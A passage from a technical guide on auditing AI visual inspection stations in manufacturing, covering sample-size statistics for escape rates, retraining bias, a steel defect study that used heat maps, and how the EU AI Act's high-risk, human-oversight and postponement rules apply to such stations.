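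A good station can also fail the audit by chance. With deferral, the station in the running example passes about 9,300 parts a day, of which three are defective, so its true escape rate is 0.03%, a third of the limit. But a sample of 2,995 parts would still contain at least one escape 62% of the time. To reduce this risk, the plant can decide in advance to tolerate one escape in a sample of about 4,740 parts, or two in about 6,300. It should not extend a failed audit until the results look acceptable, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

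The calculation assumes that the auditor finds every defect. If the auditor misses 20% of them, the sample has to grow from 2,995 to 3,744 parts. The sample must also be random. An inspector who picks parts from the top of each box may see only those made just before the box was full.

A long audit can hide a recent change. Over 60 days, a plant might replace a lamp, a tool and a supplier, and the audit result would average over all these conditions. Smaller samples can still reveal a large problem quickly. If a fault raises the escape rate to 2%, an audit of 50 parts a day has a 64% chance of finding an escape on the first day and an 87% chance within two days.

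Audited parts can also reduce the bias in retraining, but only slowly. By auditing 50 parts a day, the plant would find one or two escapes in 100 days, far too few to train a network to recognize them. Engineers can find more by sampling extra parts with scores just below the deferral threshold. They must then give these parts less weight when they estimate the overall escape rate, because each one represents fewer parts on the line.

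In the December 2025 steel study, the researchers checked the unflagged images using heat maps of where the networks had found evidence. They picked out 67 more images in which the networks had focused on the wrong area. This method can reveal correct predictions based on the wrong part of an image, which a check of the labels would miss. But the researchers had to look through thousands of images, which a plant could not do every day.

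### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* summarises these duties as Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The researchers themselves judge that their guidelines satisfy these duties, but they acknowledge that the guidelines give no exact instructions for documentation and logging.

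Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people responsible can understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias. Sending doubtful parts to a person is not enough if that person routinely accepts the machine's suggestion. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. For systems that keep learning in use, it also calls for measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs. A station that retrains on its own unchecked decisions would create such a loop.

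Whether these duties apply to an inspection station depends on what it does. The guide says that inspecting safety components for transport or critical infrastructure is clearly high-risk, while inspecting for cosmetic flaws often is not. The first claim is less certain than it sounds, because the Act's test is whether the AI system is itself a safety component of a regulated product or has one of the uses listed in the Act. A camera station that checks train wheel bearings does not become part of the train, so inspecting a safety component does not automatically make the station one. A vision system that stops a machine when a hand gets too close has a much more obvious safety function.

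The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the European Commission's original proposal, the earlier date was for the uses listed in the Act, including safety components of critical infrastructure, and the later date was for AI in products under EU safety laws, such as machinery. The final rules for machinery may differ from the proposal, so machine builders should check the adopted text before relying on the later date.
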